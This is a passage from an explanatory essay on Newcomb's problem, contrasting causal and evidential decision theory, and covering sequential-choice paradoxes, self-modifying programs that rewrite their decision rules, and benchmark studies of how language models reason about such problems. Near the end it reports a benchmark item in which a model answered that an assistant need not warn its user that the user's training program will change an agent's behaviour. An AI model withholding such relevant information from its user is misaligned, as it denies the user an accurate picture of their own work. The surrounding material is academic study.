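Only the soda problem is time-invariant if we judge by what decisions cause, and the causal agent handles it consistently. If we judge by average results, only Newcomb's problem is time-invariant, and the evidential agent handles it consistently. Each theory therefore passes the time-invariance test when the test is interpreted in that theory's terms. To show that both theories fail, Yudkowsky needs a third account of how outcomes depend on decisions, which timeless decision theory is meant to supply. The argument from time-invariance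 can't be a neutral reason to adopt timeless decision theory if it already relies on that theory's account of dependence.

The two theories also differ in other respects, even though their excuses are on a par. A causal theorist can criticize eating chocolate without mentioning inconsistency, since it gives up $1,000 and can't change the soda. Evidential theorists usually reply that one-boxers end up richer. In response, Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. By the time they choose, most one-boxers have a million dollars available to them and most two-boxers don't. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes success more seriously as a standard, but argues that evidential agents' wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory because their success doesn't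 generalize.

The soda example is also a weaker objection to the evidential rule than the figures suggest. Suppose the agent knows that she follows this rule and will eat chocolate after either soda. Eating it is then no evidence of which soda she drank, so she has no reason to raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. Defenders of the rule make a similar point about a smoker who fears that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Her craving, or "tickle", is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky stipulates that the soda's effect is unconscious, so the agent has no craving she can notice. But the soda must then be able to influence how she reasons, or her choice won't be evidence of which soda she drank.

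Yudkowsky also appeals to the reactions of four friends, which is weak evidence of how people see these cases. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem, and 65% took one box. But the stakes were only about a dollar, and the computer program that had supposedly predicted their choices didn't exist.

### An ordinary problem of time consistency

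Some economists see nothing in Newcomb's problem that calls for a new theory. In 1982, Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter argued that the government in Kydland and Prescott's inflation model faces the same problem, with the public as the predictor. John Broome later made the comparison more explicit. In the earlier example, where the government chose between inflation of 0% and 2%, the outcomes line up as follows:

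| Rank | Newcomb's problem | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Takes both, predicted to take one: $1,001,000 | Chooses 2%, people expected 0%: harm of 16 |
| Second | Takes one, predicted to take one: $1,000,000 | Chooses 0%, people expected 0%: harm of 20 |
| Third | Takes both, predicted to take both: $1,000 | Chooses 2%, people expected 2%: harm of 24 |
| Worst | Takes one, predicted to take both: $0 | Chooses 0%, people expected 2%: harm of 28 |

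On this reading, whether the agent should take one box or two depends on when she is deciding. Before the prediction, she should commit to taking one box if she can, but afterward she should take both. Standard theory gives both answers, and people find the problem paradoxical because they confuse the two times. The agent lacks a means of commitment. Governments address the same problem by building institutions, such as independent central banks, rather than by revising the theory of choice.

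Defenders of this reading accept that the causal agent is dynamically inconsistent. Her preferences don't reverse, but economists' definition doesn't require a reversal, since it also covers Kydland and Prescott's government, whose aims stay the same. These defenders regard the inconsistency as a harmful result of being unable to commit, not as a defect in her reasoning, and they see no reason to expect any decision rule to prevent such harm in every situation.

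The comparison is weaker in one respect. The public in the inflation model works out what any government would do in that position, so a government privately determined to keep inflation at zero would gain nothing unless people could tell it apart from the others. Newcomb's predictor can, by assumption, tell agents apart. An agent who would reliably take one box would therefore get the million without any institution to hold her to it, which is why Yudkowsky thinks a better decision rule could replace a commitment device.

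### One decision spread over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so the process that begins when the predictor interviews the agent and ends when she picks up a box is a single decision. They therefore reject the idea that she faces two questions with two answers. Her psychological make-up is a common cause of the prediction and the choice.

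Viger and colleagues compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the shot, because the ball has already left the club. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that, whether she has hit the ball well or badly, she may as well stop swinging after impact. But she will keep hitting bad shots, because a swing that is going to stop early is already different at impact. Viger and colleagues think the two-boxer makes the same mistake when she treats her final choice as separate from what came before.

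Viger and colleagues also imagine that a player falls ill after her interview and a friend takes her place. The predictor never studied the friend, so the friend should take both boxes. The dominance argument implies that the original player should too, which they take as a sign that the argument leaves out something important about her situation.

The golfer example does show that planning to stop early is a mistake. A causal agent can agree, since she too would like to settle on taking one box before the interview. The disagreement is about what someone should do if she has reached the final moment and can still choose. Viger and colleagues allow that players may change their minds several times after the interview, but say that the predictor will nearly always have foreseen their final choice. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

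Coherence doesn't clearly favor one box either. A philosopher who has defended dominance all her life acts consistently with her past when she takes both boxes. A common cause also doesn't distinguish Newcomb's problem from the gum problem, where a gene influences both the chewing and the abscesses. Viger and colleagues could answer that in Newcomb's problem the common cause includes the agent's own reasoning. But that answer goes back to Yudkowsky's contrast between a predictor who responds to how the agent decides and a gene that does not.

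### The case for taking both boxes

Neal, a statistician, thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. In Neal's account, the predictor sorts people into groups by ordinary facts such as height, education and place of birth, and predicts each person's choice from how often members of their group have taken one box.

Even crude groups can make a predictor accurate enough for the evidential rule to favor one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. By always predicting one box for the smaller group and randomly predicting it for about 14% of the larger one, the predictor can correctly predict about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under the evidential rule is $770,000 for one box and $231,000 for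 two. The player must not know too much about her group, or she could estimate before choosing how likely the box is to be full, and her choice would no longer be evidence about it.

Neal argues for taking both boxes in this game by starting from a case where nearly everyone agrees and changing it in steps:

1. A lesion causes cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.
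2. The lesion doesn't affect desires. It makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. Neal thinks they should still smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.
3. In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor fills everyone's box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves everyone's box empty if most would take two.
4. In the standard problem, the predictor makes a separate prediction for each player from her group.

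The impersonal problem undermines the argument that one-boxers end up richer. Suppose a player knows that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, thinks the two equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that most people would do the same and that her box is full. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But if anyone's box is full, everyone's is, so in any population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

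In the standard problem, many influences might connect a player's choice with the choices of people like her. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading, any of which might affect how they reason about boxes. If the player knew which influences were at work, Neal thinks it would be obvious that she should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the influences are, Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them. Ahmed would dispute this inference for the reason he gives about the genetic test. Evidential theorists could also dispute the claim that she should take both if she knew the influences, since it rests on an intuition they may not share.

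With Neal's predictor, a causal agent would also pay nothing to resolve privately in advance to take one box, because the resolution wouldn't change her height or birthplace and so wouldn't change the prediction. By Yudkowsky's own test, this version belongs with the gum problem. The causal agent takes both boxes whenever she is asked, so she isn't inconsistent. Neal suggests that functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, might recommend two boxes here as well, because the predictor doesn't model how the player decides.

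Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how much depends on this feature of the predictor by asking which decision rule a policymaker should instill in a population if everyone is going to play Newcomb's game. Let Δ be the amount by which switching people from the evidential rule to the causal one raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. With the usual prizes, causal agents receive $1,000 more from the clear box but lose an average of $1,000,000 × Δ from the closed one, so they do better only if Δ is below 0.001.

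When the predictor relies on birthplace and height, Δ is zero and causal agents finish $1,000 ahead. When it recognizes both kinds of agent 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and causal agents finish $979,000 behind, which is exactly what a causal agent would pay to bind herself. A causal theorist can accept this result, because instilling a rule in people before the prediction is a form of early commitment.

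Neal makes an exception to two-boxing for predictors with near-perfect accuracy, which in Neal's view would require simulating the player's thoughts in such detail that the simulation was conscious. The player then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Assuming that the odds are even and that she cares about the real player in either case, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more by the causal rule, so she takes one box without having bound herself to do so.

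The charge of inconsistency is therefore most serious when the predictor responds to the player's resolutions without creating a conscious copy of her. Neal finds it hard to say whether any simulation could meet both conditions. But a predictor may not need to simulate anyone. Sjölander mentions that eye movements and body language could reveal how a person makes decisions, and the driver in the desert only needs to be good at telling when a traveler is lying.

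## Causal decision theory over a sequence of choices

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent gives one answer before the prediction and another after it. In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's problem *Newcomb Insurance*, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent makes any choice. Even so, she follows a plan that she knows is worse than another.

The game has two stages. She first chooses whether to take only a closed box or to take both it and a clear, empty box. The closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box and nothing if it expected her to take both. Then, before anyone opens the closed box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. If she bets that it did, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it did not, she wins $75 or loses $25. She knows all the rules from the start. The table shows her total winnings under each plan.

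| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. We work backward, starting with the bet. Whichever boxes she has taken, betting on the predictor is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and betting against it is worth −$24. She therefore bets on the predictor, as she would at any accuracy above 75%.

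When she chooses between the boxes, she knows she will bet this way. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected her to take one box. Taking one box is worth $125 × p − $75 × (1 − p) = $200 × p − $75, and taking both is worth $25. She takes one box if p is above 1/2 and both if it is below. As she leans toward either choice, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected it, which makes that choice look even better.

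She will thus take one box or two and then bet on the predictor. Each of these plans is dominated by a different one. Taking two boxes and betting against the predictor always pays $50 more than taking one and betting on it, and taking one box and betting against the predictor always pays $50 more than taking two and betting on it.

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), Ahmed traces such results to how causal decision theory treats evidence. When the agent chooses between the boxes, she ignores the fact that her choice is evidence of what the predictor expected, because she can't affect the prediction. Once she has chosen, she bets money based on that same evidence.

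### Ahmed's argument against dominance

Ahmed uses the case to attack the reasoning behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. The case for taking both boxes relies on the principle that an act is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative would have.
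2. Anyone who accepts this principle for single acts must accept a similar one for sequences of acts.
3. In Newcomb Insurance, a causal agent follows a sequence that she knows to be worse than an identifiable alternative.
4. Causal theorists must therefore reject the principle for sequences, which leaves them no reason to accept it for single acts.

If the argument succeeds, it removes one reason for taking both boxes without showing that taking one is rational. An evidential agent also violates the principle for sequences, since she takes one box and bets on the predictor. Neal notes that Ahmed accepts this. Ahmed wants to show that causal theorists can't use "you could have done better" as an objection to evidential agents alone.

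### What the agent controls

Causal theorists can reject step 2. Weirich distinguishes the acts open to an agent now, which she controls directly, from sequences of acts, which she controls only indirectly. On this view, she should compare her present options with one another, and a sequence is rational if each act in it is rational.

Schwarz gives a similar reply in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The reason to avoid an act you know is worse is that you should make the most of your present situation. When the agent chooses between the boxes, she can't also choose her bet, so she must predict it as she would someone else's act. (Defenders of time-slice rationality, who judge a person one moment at a time, take this idea further.) Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

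Schwarz admits that the comparison is incomplete, because the prisoners want different things, while this agent wants the largest total payoff at both stages and learns nothing unexpected between them. She misses the better plan because it differs from hers in both acts. Suppose she is taking one box, confident that the predictor expected it, and expects to get $125. If she changed only her choice of boxes, she would get $25, because she would still bet on the predictor. If she changed only her bet, she would get $75. She would have to change both to get $175, and she can't do that at any point.

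This is a good answer to step 2 because it explains why dominance could hold for acts but fail for sequences. But Schwarz accepts the odd consequence that an agent who has settled on one box should bet on the predictor if the two choices come a moment apart, but not if she makes them at once, even though nothing relevant happens in between.

Schwarz also denies that any of the agent's preferences reverse. At both stages she would rather take two boxes and bet against the predictor than do what she actually does, but given that she is taking one box, she would rather bet on the predictor.

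### When the power to bind oneself is harmful

In Newcomb Insurance, a causal agent fails Schwarz's test of dynamic consistency. She could not choose in advance any plan that she can implement step by step, because she would always prefer the plan that dominates it.

The plans that dominate them aren't choosable either. If she settled on taking two boxes and betting against the predictor, she would expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both, and so would expect to lose $25. She would then prefer to take one box and bet against the predictor for a certain $75. But if she settled on that, she would expect the closed box to be full, and would prefer to take both and win $175. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided between plans.

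An option is *stable* if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure that she will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is stable. In Newcomb Insurance, no plan is stable, but once the agent takes her later bet as given, taking one box and taking two are both stable. Versions of causal decision theory differ on what she should then do:

- *Permissive* causal decision theory allows any stable option.
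- *Best-equilibrium* causal decision theory, which Schwarz favors, allows only the stable option that she expects to turn out best if she chooses it. She therefore takes one box, bets on the predictor and expects about $125.

In a further example, from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, she can also choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin. The predictor always foresees whether she will take one box, take two or toss the coin. It can't foresee how the coin will land, so if she tosses it, the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

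If she could fix her whole plan in advance, the only choosable plan would be to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. Once she was sure of following this plan, no other would be worth more to her. It is worth $75, with an average of $50 from the closed box and 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $25 = $25 from the bet. But if she makes the choices separately, the best-equilibrium rule tells her to take one box and bet on the predictor, which is worth $125, so being able to bind herself costs her $50.

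Ulysses and Column both gain from being able to bind themselves, because having that ability doesn't change their circumstances. In the coin game, it changes what the agent is likely to find in the box. If she can't bind herself, she can settle on taking one box, and the predictor fills it. The ability to bind herself prevents her from settling on one box, because she would immediately prefer to take two and bet against the predictor. With the contents of the box held fixed, the ability does her no harm. When the box is full, she gets $125 on average either way. When it is empty, she gets $25 on average with the ability and loses $75 without it.

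### Could anyone face Newcomb Insurance?

Neal, who defends taking both boxes in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance by ordinary means. The player must believe that the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, even after she considers how she made up her mind. But a player who compares whole plans will keep changing her mind, which makes her hard to predict.

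Neal imagines such a player with a display that reads "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A hidden timer will make the number on the display final at a moment she can't anticipate. Whenever she has left it at "1" for a while, she becomes more confident that the closed box is full and switches to "2". Then she becomes more confident that the box is empty and switches back. Her final choice could depend on when a thought about dinner distracted her. A predictor that knew only her background couldn't foresee this, so Neal thinks it would have to simulate her thoughts in detail.

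The player might then be the simulation herself, which removes the conflict. Suppose she is sure that her counterpart will take one box and bet on the predictor, and she considers taking two boxes and betting against it. If she is real, she gets $175. If she is the simulation, the predictor leaves the box empty and the real player loses $75. The average is $50, compared with $125 if she does the same as her counterpart. Taking one box and betting on the predictor is now a stable plan, and she can carry out both steps.

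Neal's objection depends on players who compare whole plans. Neal acknowledges that backward induction seems to lead to a stable choice, although that choice depends on the player's initial beliefs. If a predictor knew that the player reasoned backward and followed the best-equilibrium rule, it could expect her to take one box without simulating anything. Neal also assumes that the players are human. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict what it will do.

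### Plans that lose money

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a causal agent pays to avoid an offer he could decline for free. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She can't have predicted that he would take both, so at least one box holds money, and he must think at least one has a 50% chance or better of holding it. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so he loses $0.25 on average. If he foresees this the day before, he will pay $0.20 to cancel the offer.

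This example is a problem for a buyer who relies on the beliefs he held before deliberating. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that an agent who chooses only stable options can't decide to buy a box, because she will expect it to be empty once she decides on it. Buying neither isn't stable either, since she would then expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz thinks she should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she can expect a profit and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

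Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a case that is harder to avoid. A predictor guesses which of three boxes, A, B or C, an agent will end up with. It is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to have guessed either of the other two. It leaves the predicted box empty, puts $100 in the next one and puts a bill for $100 in the one after that, with A following C. After the agent picks a box, an assistant offers, for $60, to swap it for the next one. She knows beforehand that the offer is coming.

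Suppose she picks A. She will end up with A or B, so there is a 90% chance that the predictor expected one of those. In both cases B is worth $100 more than A. There is a 10% chance that it expected C, in which case B is worth $200 less. On average, B is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70 more than A, whether she expects to swap or not, so she pays the $60 to swap. The same reasoning applies if she starts with B or C. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she can expect to lose $60, and she could have picked that box to begin with.

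Permissive and best-equilibrium agents both incur a loss. Gallow's argument needs only the principle that, between two options, an agent should choose the one that has the higher causal expected utility whichever she is going to choose. Gallow accepts this principle and compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which each of the agent's successive selves chooses rationally but the combined result is bad.

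Schwarz objects that people who care only about the group's total can't create a tragedy of the commons, and that at both stages this agent cares only about her total payoff. In his view, the setup favors evidential agents, as Newcomb's problem does. With a perfect predictor, an evidential agent who picks A and keeps it will find it empty. A causal agent who picks A will find the bill in it, because the predictor knew she would swap it for B, so she saves $100 by paying $60.

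If Schwarz is right, she loses money because the predictor knows that she is willing to swap. Before it fills the boxes, she would pay up to $60 to bind herself to keep whichever box she picks. Yudkowsky points to the same wish to precommit in Newcomb's problem.

### Which versions are consistent

These conflicts arise when an agent's choices are evidence about something they can't affect. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the conflicts aren't limited to causal or evidential decision theory, because any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar trouble under the assumptions about belief that the charges of inconsistency require.

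Schwarz proves limited guarantees for rational agents whose basic desires don't change and who learn nothing relevant between choices. Under permissive causal decision theory, every choosable plan is implementable if the agent meets two further conditions. She must know what she would do after each act now open to her. And if she is certain she will follow a plan, she must also be certain that taking its first step would lead her to take the rest. The converse fails, because in Newcomb Insurance she can implement plans she couldn't have chosen in advance.

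Permissiveness also has a drawback, as another of Ahmed's cases, *Psycho Insurance*, shows. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected the agent to press it, and pays $1 if it didn't. She can then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the predictor expected. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz explains that a permissive agent may be allowed to do this, although he isn't certain that pressing is stable. A best-equilibrium agent bets on the prediction without pressing the button, and expects to win $0.50.

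However, best-equilibrium agents can fail to carry out a choosable plan (one they could choose in advance), as in the coin game. Schwarz shows that, under the same two conditions, this happens only if having control over the whole sequence would be bad news about the agent's options. Gallow's case is consistent with both guarantees, but only because none of its plans is choosable in Schwarz's strict sense. If we also count as choosable the plans that an undecided agent might end up following, she could start on a plan to keep her box and then pay $60 to abandon it.

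## Agents that would rewrite their own decision rule

The television viewer's timer only stops her from watching one more episode, and Column's device settles only one game. A computer program that can edit its own code could bind itself far more widely, using almost no resources, by changing the rule it uses to make all its later decisions. Yudkowsky brings artificial intelligence into his argument at this point.

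An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it does not wish that it used a different decision rule. Yudkowsky presents this as a generalization of dynamic consistency. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its later self would decide differently, though it may be unable to act on that wish. Before he sails, Ulysses wishes that his later self, hearing the Sirens, would choose by a rule that kept the ship on course. Someone who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets being a two-boxer is also reflectively inconsistent.

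An agent can also wish for a different decision rule without expecting to abandon any plan, for instance if someone offers to pay her for thinking in a particular way.

Yudkowsky knew of no general method for comparing the expected utilities of decision rules. So to show that an agent is reflectively inconsistent, we need a specific problem in which we can calculate each rule's expected utility.

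### The causal agent's patch

Suppose a program follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. The predictor, who is never wrong, will examine the program's code this weekend. Today the program can leave its code unchanged or add an exception that makes it take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

- If it leaves the code alone, the predictor will expect it to take both boxes and leave the closed one empty, so it will get $1,000.
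- If it adds the exception, the predictor will fill the closed box, so it will get $1,000,000.

The program adds the exception for the same causal reason that a person would resolve in advance to take one box.

The exception can be worth adding even if the program is unlikely to meet a predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the exception adds $979,000 to the expected payoff of each game played. If the program estimates its chance of ever playing at 1 in 100,000, the exception is still worth $9.79, which is probably more than the cost of changing a line of code.

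However, a program that can easily add an exception can also easily delete it. Once the closed box is full, the causal rule favors deleting the exception and taking both boxes for an extra $1,000. A predictor who foresaw the deletion would leave the box empty. The edit therefore has to change how the program judges later edits as well as how it chooses boxes. If it does, the program will have no reason to undo it, unlike the impatient agent who would pay on day 10 to escape her commitment.

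An agent could also refuse to rewrite its decision rule. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money would persuade it to act as if its choice controlled the box's contents. This agent is reflectively consistent, but only because it values its rule for its own sake. The argument for rewriting the rule applies to agents that care only about results.

### What the program would become

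The edited program would not follow timeless decision theory. Suppose it edits itself at noon on June 1, and on June 2 it meets a predictor who examined its code in May. The edit can't affect what that predictor put in the box, so by the causal rule, an edit that made the program take only that box would cost it $1,000 whether the box was full or empty. The best edit by that rule therefore makes the program take one box only when the prediction depends on what the program was like after noon on June 1.

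The table shows what each kind of agent gets from a predictor who is never wrong and who foresees any edits.

| | Predictor examined the agent before June 1 | Predictor examined the agent after June 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal program, unedited | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal program, edited on June 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that has always followed TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The date matters only because it usually shows whether the edit could have influenced the prediction. If a predictor made its forecast on June 3 from a copy of the code saved in May, the edited program would take both boxes. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it would cooperate if the copy was made after the edit, because the edit also determined what that copy would do, but it would defect against a copy made in May, even if that copy had since made the same edit for the same reasons.

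A TDT agent does not make these distinctions, because it considers the output of its computation wherever and whenever that computation runs. The edited program is better described as a causal agent that has made all its useful commitments at once.

Yudkowsky overlooks this limit in one passage about two agents called Gloria and Reena. Gloria works out which decision is made by the agents who do best, and makes it. Reena, a causal agent who can keep resolutions, resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any future problem like Newcomb's. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena has transformed herself wholly into Gloria. But Reena has a causal reason to imitate Gloria only when the resolution could still influence the prediction. This does not affect the more cautious claim in the paper's abstract, that causal agents would imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems.

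### The Alphabetical Box

An agent may wish for another decision rule even if its current one isn't bad. In Yudkowsky's *Alphabetical Box* problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule of taking whichever label comes first in the alphabet. Choosing A in order to save the child doesn't meet this condition, because that is choosing by consequences.

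A human probably couldn't comply, but a program could write itself an exception for that hour, and any sensible expected-utility maximizer would do so. Yet nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a better guide to decisions than weighing consequences. The agent isn't dynamically inconsistent either, because she thinks both before and during the choice that being an alphabetizer is best.

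Predictably doing worse than others also doesn't show that an agent's decision rule is at fault. In the gum problem, a causal agent with the gene chews gum and can expect to die younger than people who lack the gene and avoid gum. She may wish she had different genes, but she has no reason to wish for a different decision rule.

Yudkowsky therefore counts poor results against a rule only when the problem is fair, and proposes a test of fairness. A problem is *decision-determined* if its payoffs depend on what the agent decides or would decide, and not on the method by which she decides. The Alphabetical Box fails this test, because two agents who both take box A can get different results. The gum problem fails because the risk of death depends on genes as well as on chewing. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor treats all one-boxers alike. (Nozick's original predictor did not. It left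 the closed box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin.)

A record of past results can't establish that a problem is decision-determined, because that depends on how the problem produces its outcomes. Suppose everyone who ever took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. The results seem to depend only on the choice. But suppose B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for just a day, and by chance only the first group has tried it. People in the second group who know this should take B. By the same standard, Neal's predictor, who relies on facts such as height and birthplace, does not pose a decision-determined problem.

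### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper offered an explanation for why causal agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. If someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, they wrote, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." On this view, the problem is as unfair to causal agents as the Alphabetical Box is to people who weigh consequences.

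Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor rewards a decision, whatever the reasoning behind it. The predictor fills the box for anyone who is going to take only that one, including someone who chooses it because it comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who hated followers of some theory would instead leave their boxes empty whatever they chose.

This answers the comparison with the Alphabetical Box, but Gibbard and Harper can restate their charge to say that the predictor rewards an irrational *act*, whatever the agent's reasons for it. The restated charge assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question in dispute, so it can't settle the matter.

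Causal theorists can also offer their own standard of fairness, which is that a problem's payoffs must depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky accepts that no rule does better than the causal one in these *action-determined* problems, and that it seems fair to hold people responsible only for what they have done. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do.

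The philosopher James Joyce defended the causal agent in 1999 through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. When Irene asks, Rachel admits she wishes she were the type to refuse, but says that wishing for Irene's options doesn't mean endorsing Irene's choice. Wells makes the same point by distinguishing opportunities from decisions.

Yudkowsky answers that Rachel's wish differs from the gum chewer's wish for better genes, because to get what Irene had, Rachel needed only to be someone who would take one box, for any reason. This difference is real, and it confirms that Rachel is reflectively inconsistent on a decision-determined problem. But Rachel never denied the inconsistency, and she can repeat the causal theorist's reply that early and late decisions have different effects.

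Another objection is that decisions are supposed to affect outcomes through the acts they lead to. Rewarding someone for a decision she hasn't yet carried out would then be like paying her to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver would spend $20 on food and gas to rescue a traveler and wants $100 in return. The driver has no views about rationality and only wants to know whether he will be paid. The situation isn't artificial, because selfish people often have reason to predict what others will do.

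However, the example fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem, which lets payoffs depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. A traveler whom the driver leaves in the desert never faces the decision about paying, so the case is decision-determined only if the definition also covers what she *would* decide.

Yudkowsky adds that the driver doesn't need to be a perfect judge of character. If other people's treatment of an agent depends even slightly on what she is going to do, the causal rule miscalculates her expected utility. The error may not change her choice. In Newcomb's problem, if deciding to take one box raised the chance of a full box by only 0.0001, that increase would be worth $100, so Gloria would also take both boxes for the extra $1,000. But the error could affect a choice of amount, such as how much money to put into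 each of several plans.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone designing an AI system, because the designer chooses the program's rule before most of the predictors it will meet have examined it. Where the choice does come first, a causal theorist and Yudkowsky would both want the program to take one box. They would disagree about predictions that the designer's choice can't influence.

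### What language models do

The best-known AI systems are language models, which learn how to make decisions mostly through training, not from a rule that a designer wrote. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that test how such models reason about problems like Newcomb's. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers, such as those about what a given theory recommends, and random guessing scores 40% on them. Another 130 questions are about a model's own attitudes and have no correct answers.

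The first part is now nearly solved. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes an evaluation of decision theory.

More capable models also tend to prefer the evidential answer on the attitude questions. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend, and Anthropic found it again when testing Claude Opus 4.7. An informal check, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that all the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem. Its author suggests they may have picked up this answer from what people write online.

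The attitude scores are only a rough guide to which rule a model follows. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the people who wrote the question set describe a case where an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more like a causal agent than an evidential one. The question is whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer, although someone could say no without accepting causal decision theory.

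In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten responses at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

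Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If the probability of a match is s, cooperating is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, and defecting is worth 2 × (1 − s). Cooperating is better when s is above 75%. A causal agent would defect at any score, since its choice doesn't influence the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its written reasoning often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores, which fits neither pattern.

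The cooperation did not depend on good evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues found that the test used to produce the similarity score hardly mattered, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. The models also had no chance to bind themselves before they received the score and chose. Their choices suggest that many models will act on a reported correlation, but not that they would rewrite their decision rule to create one.

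### What training rewards

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles Newcomb's problem by design. It compares whole policies and picks the one with the best guaranteed average reward, given what it doesn't know. In the paper's version of the problem, the clear box holds $1 and the closed box holds either $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In 1,000 simulated games at each level of accuracy, the agent switched from taking both boxes to taking one at that point.

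Like Gloria, this program chooses the policy with the highest payoff without needing to precommit. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn anything about the game. The result shows that someone can build such an agent, but it doesn't show that a program with a different rule would turn itself into one.

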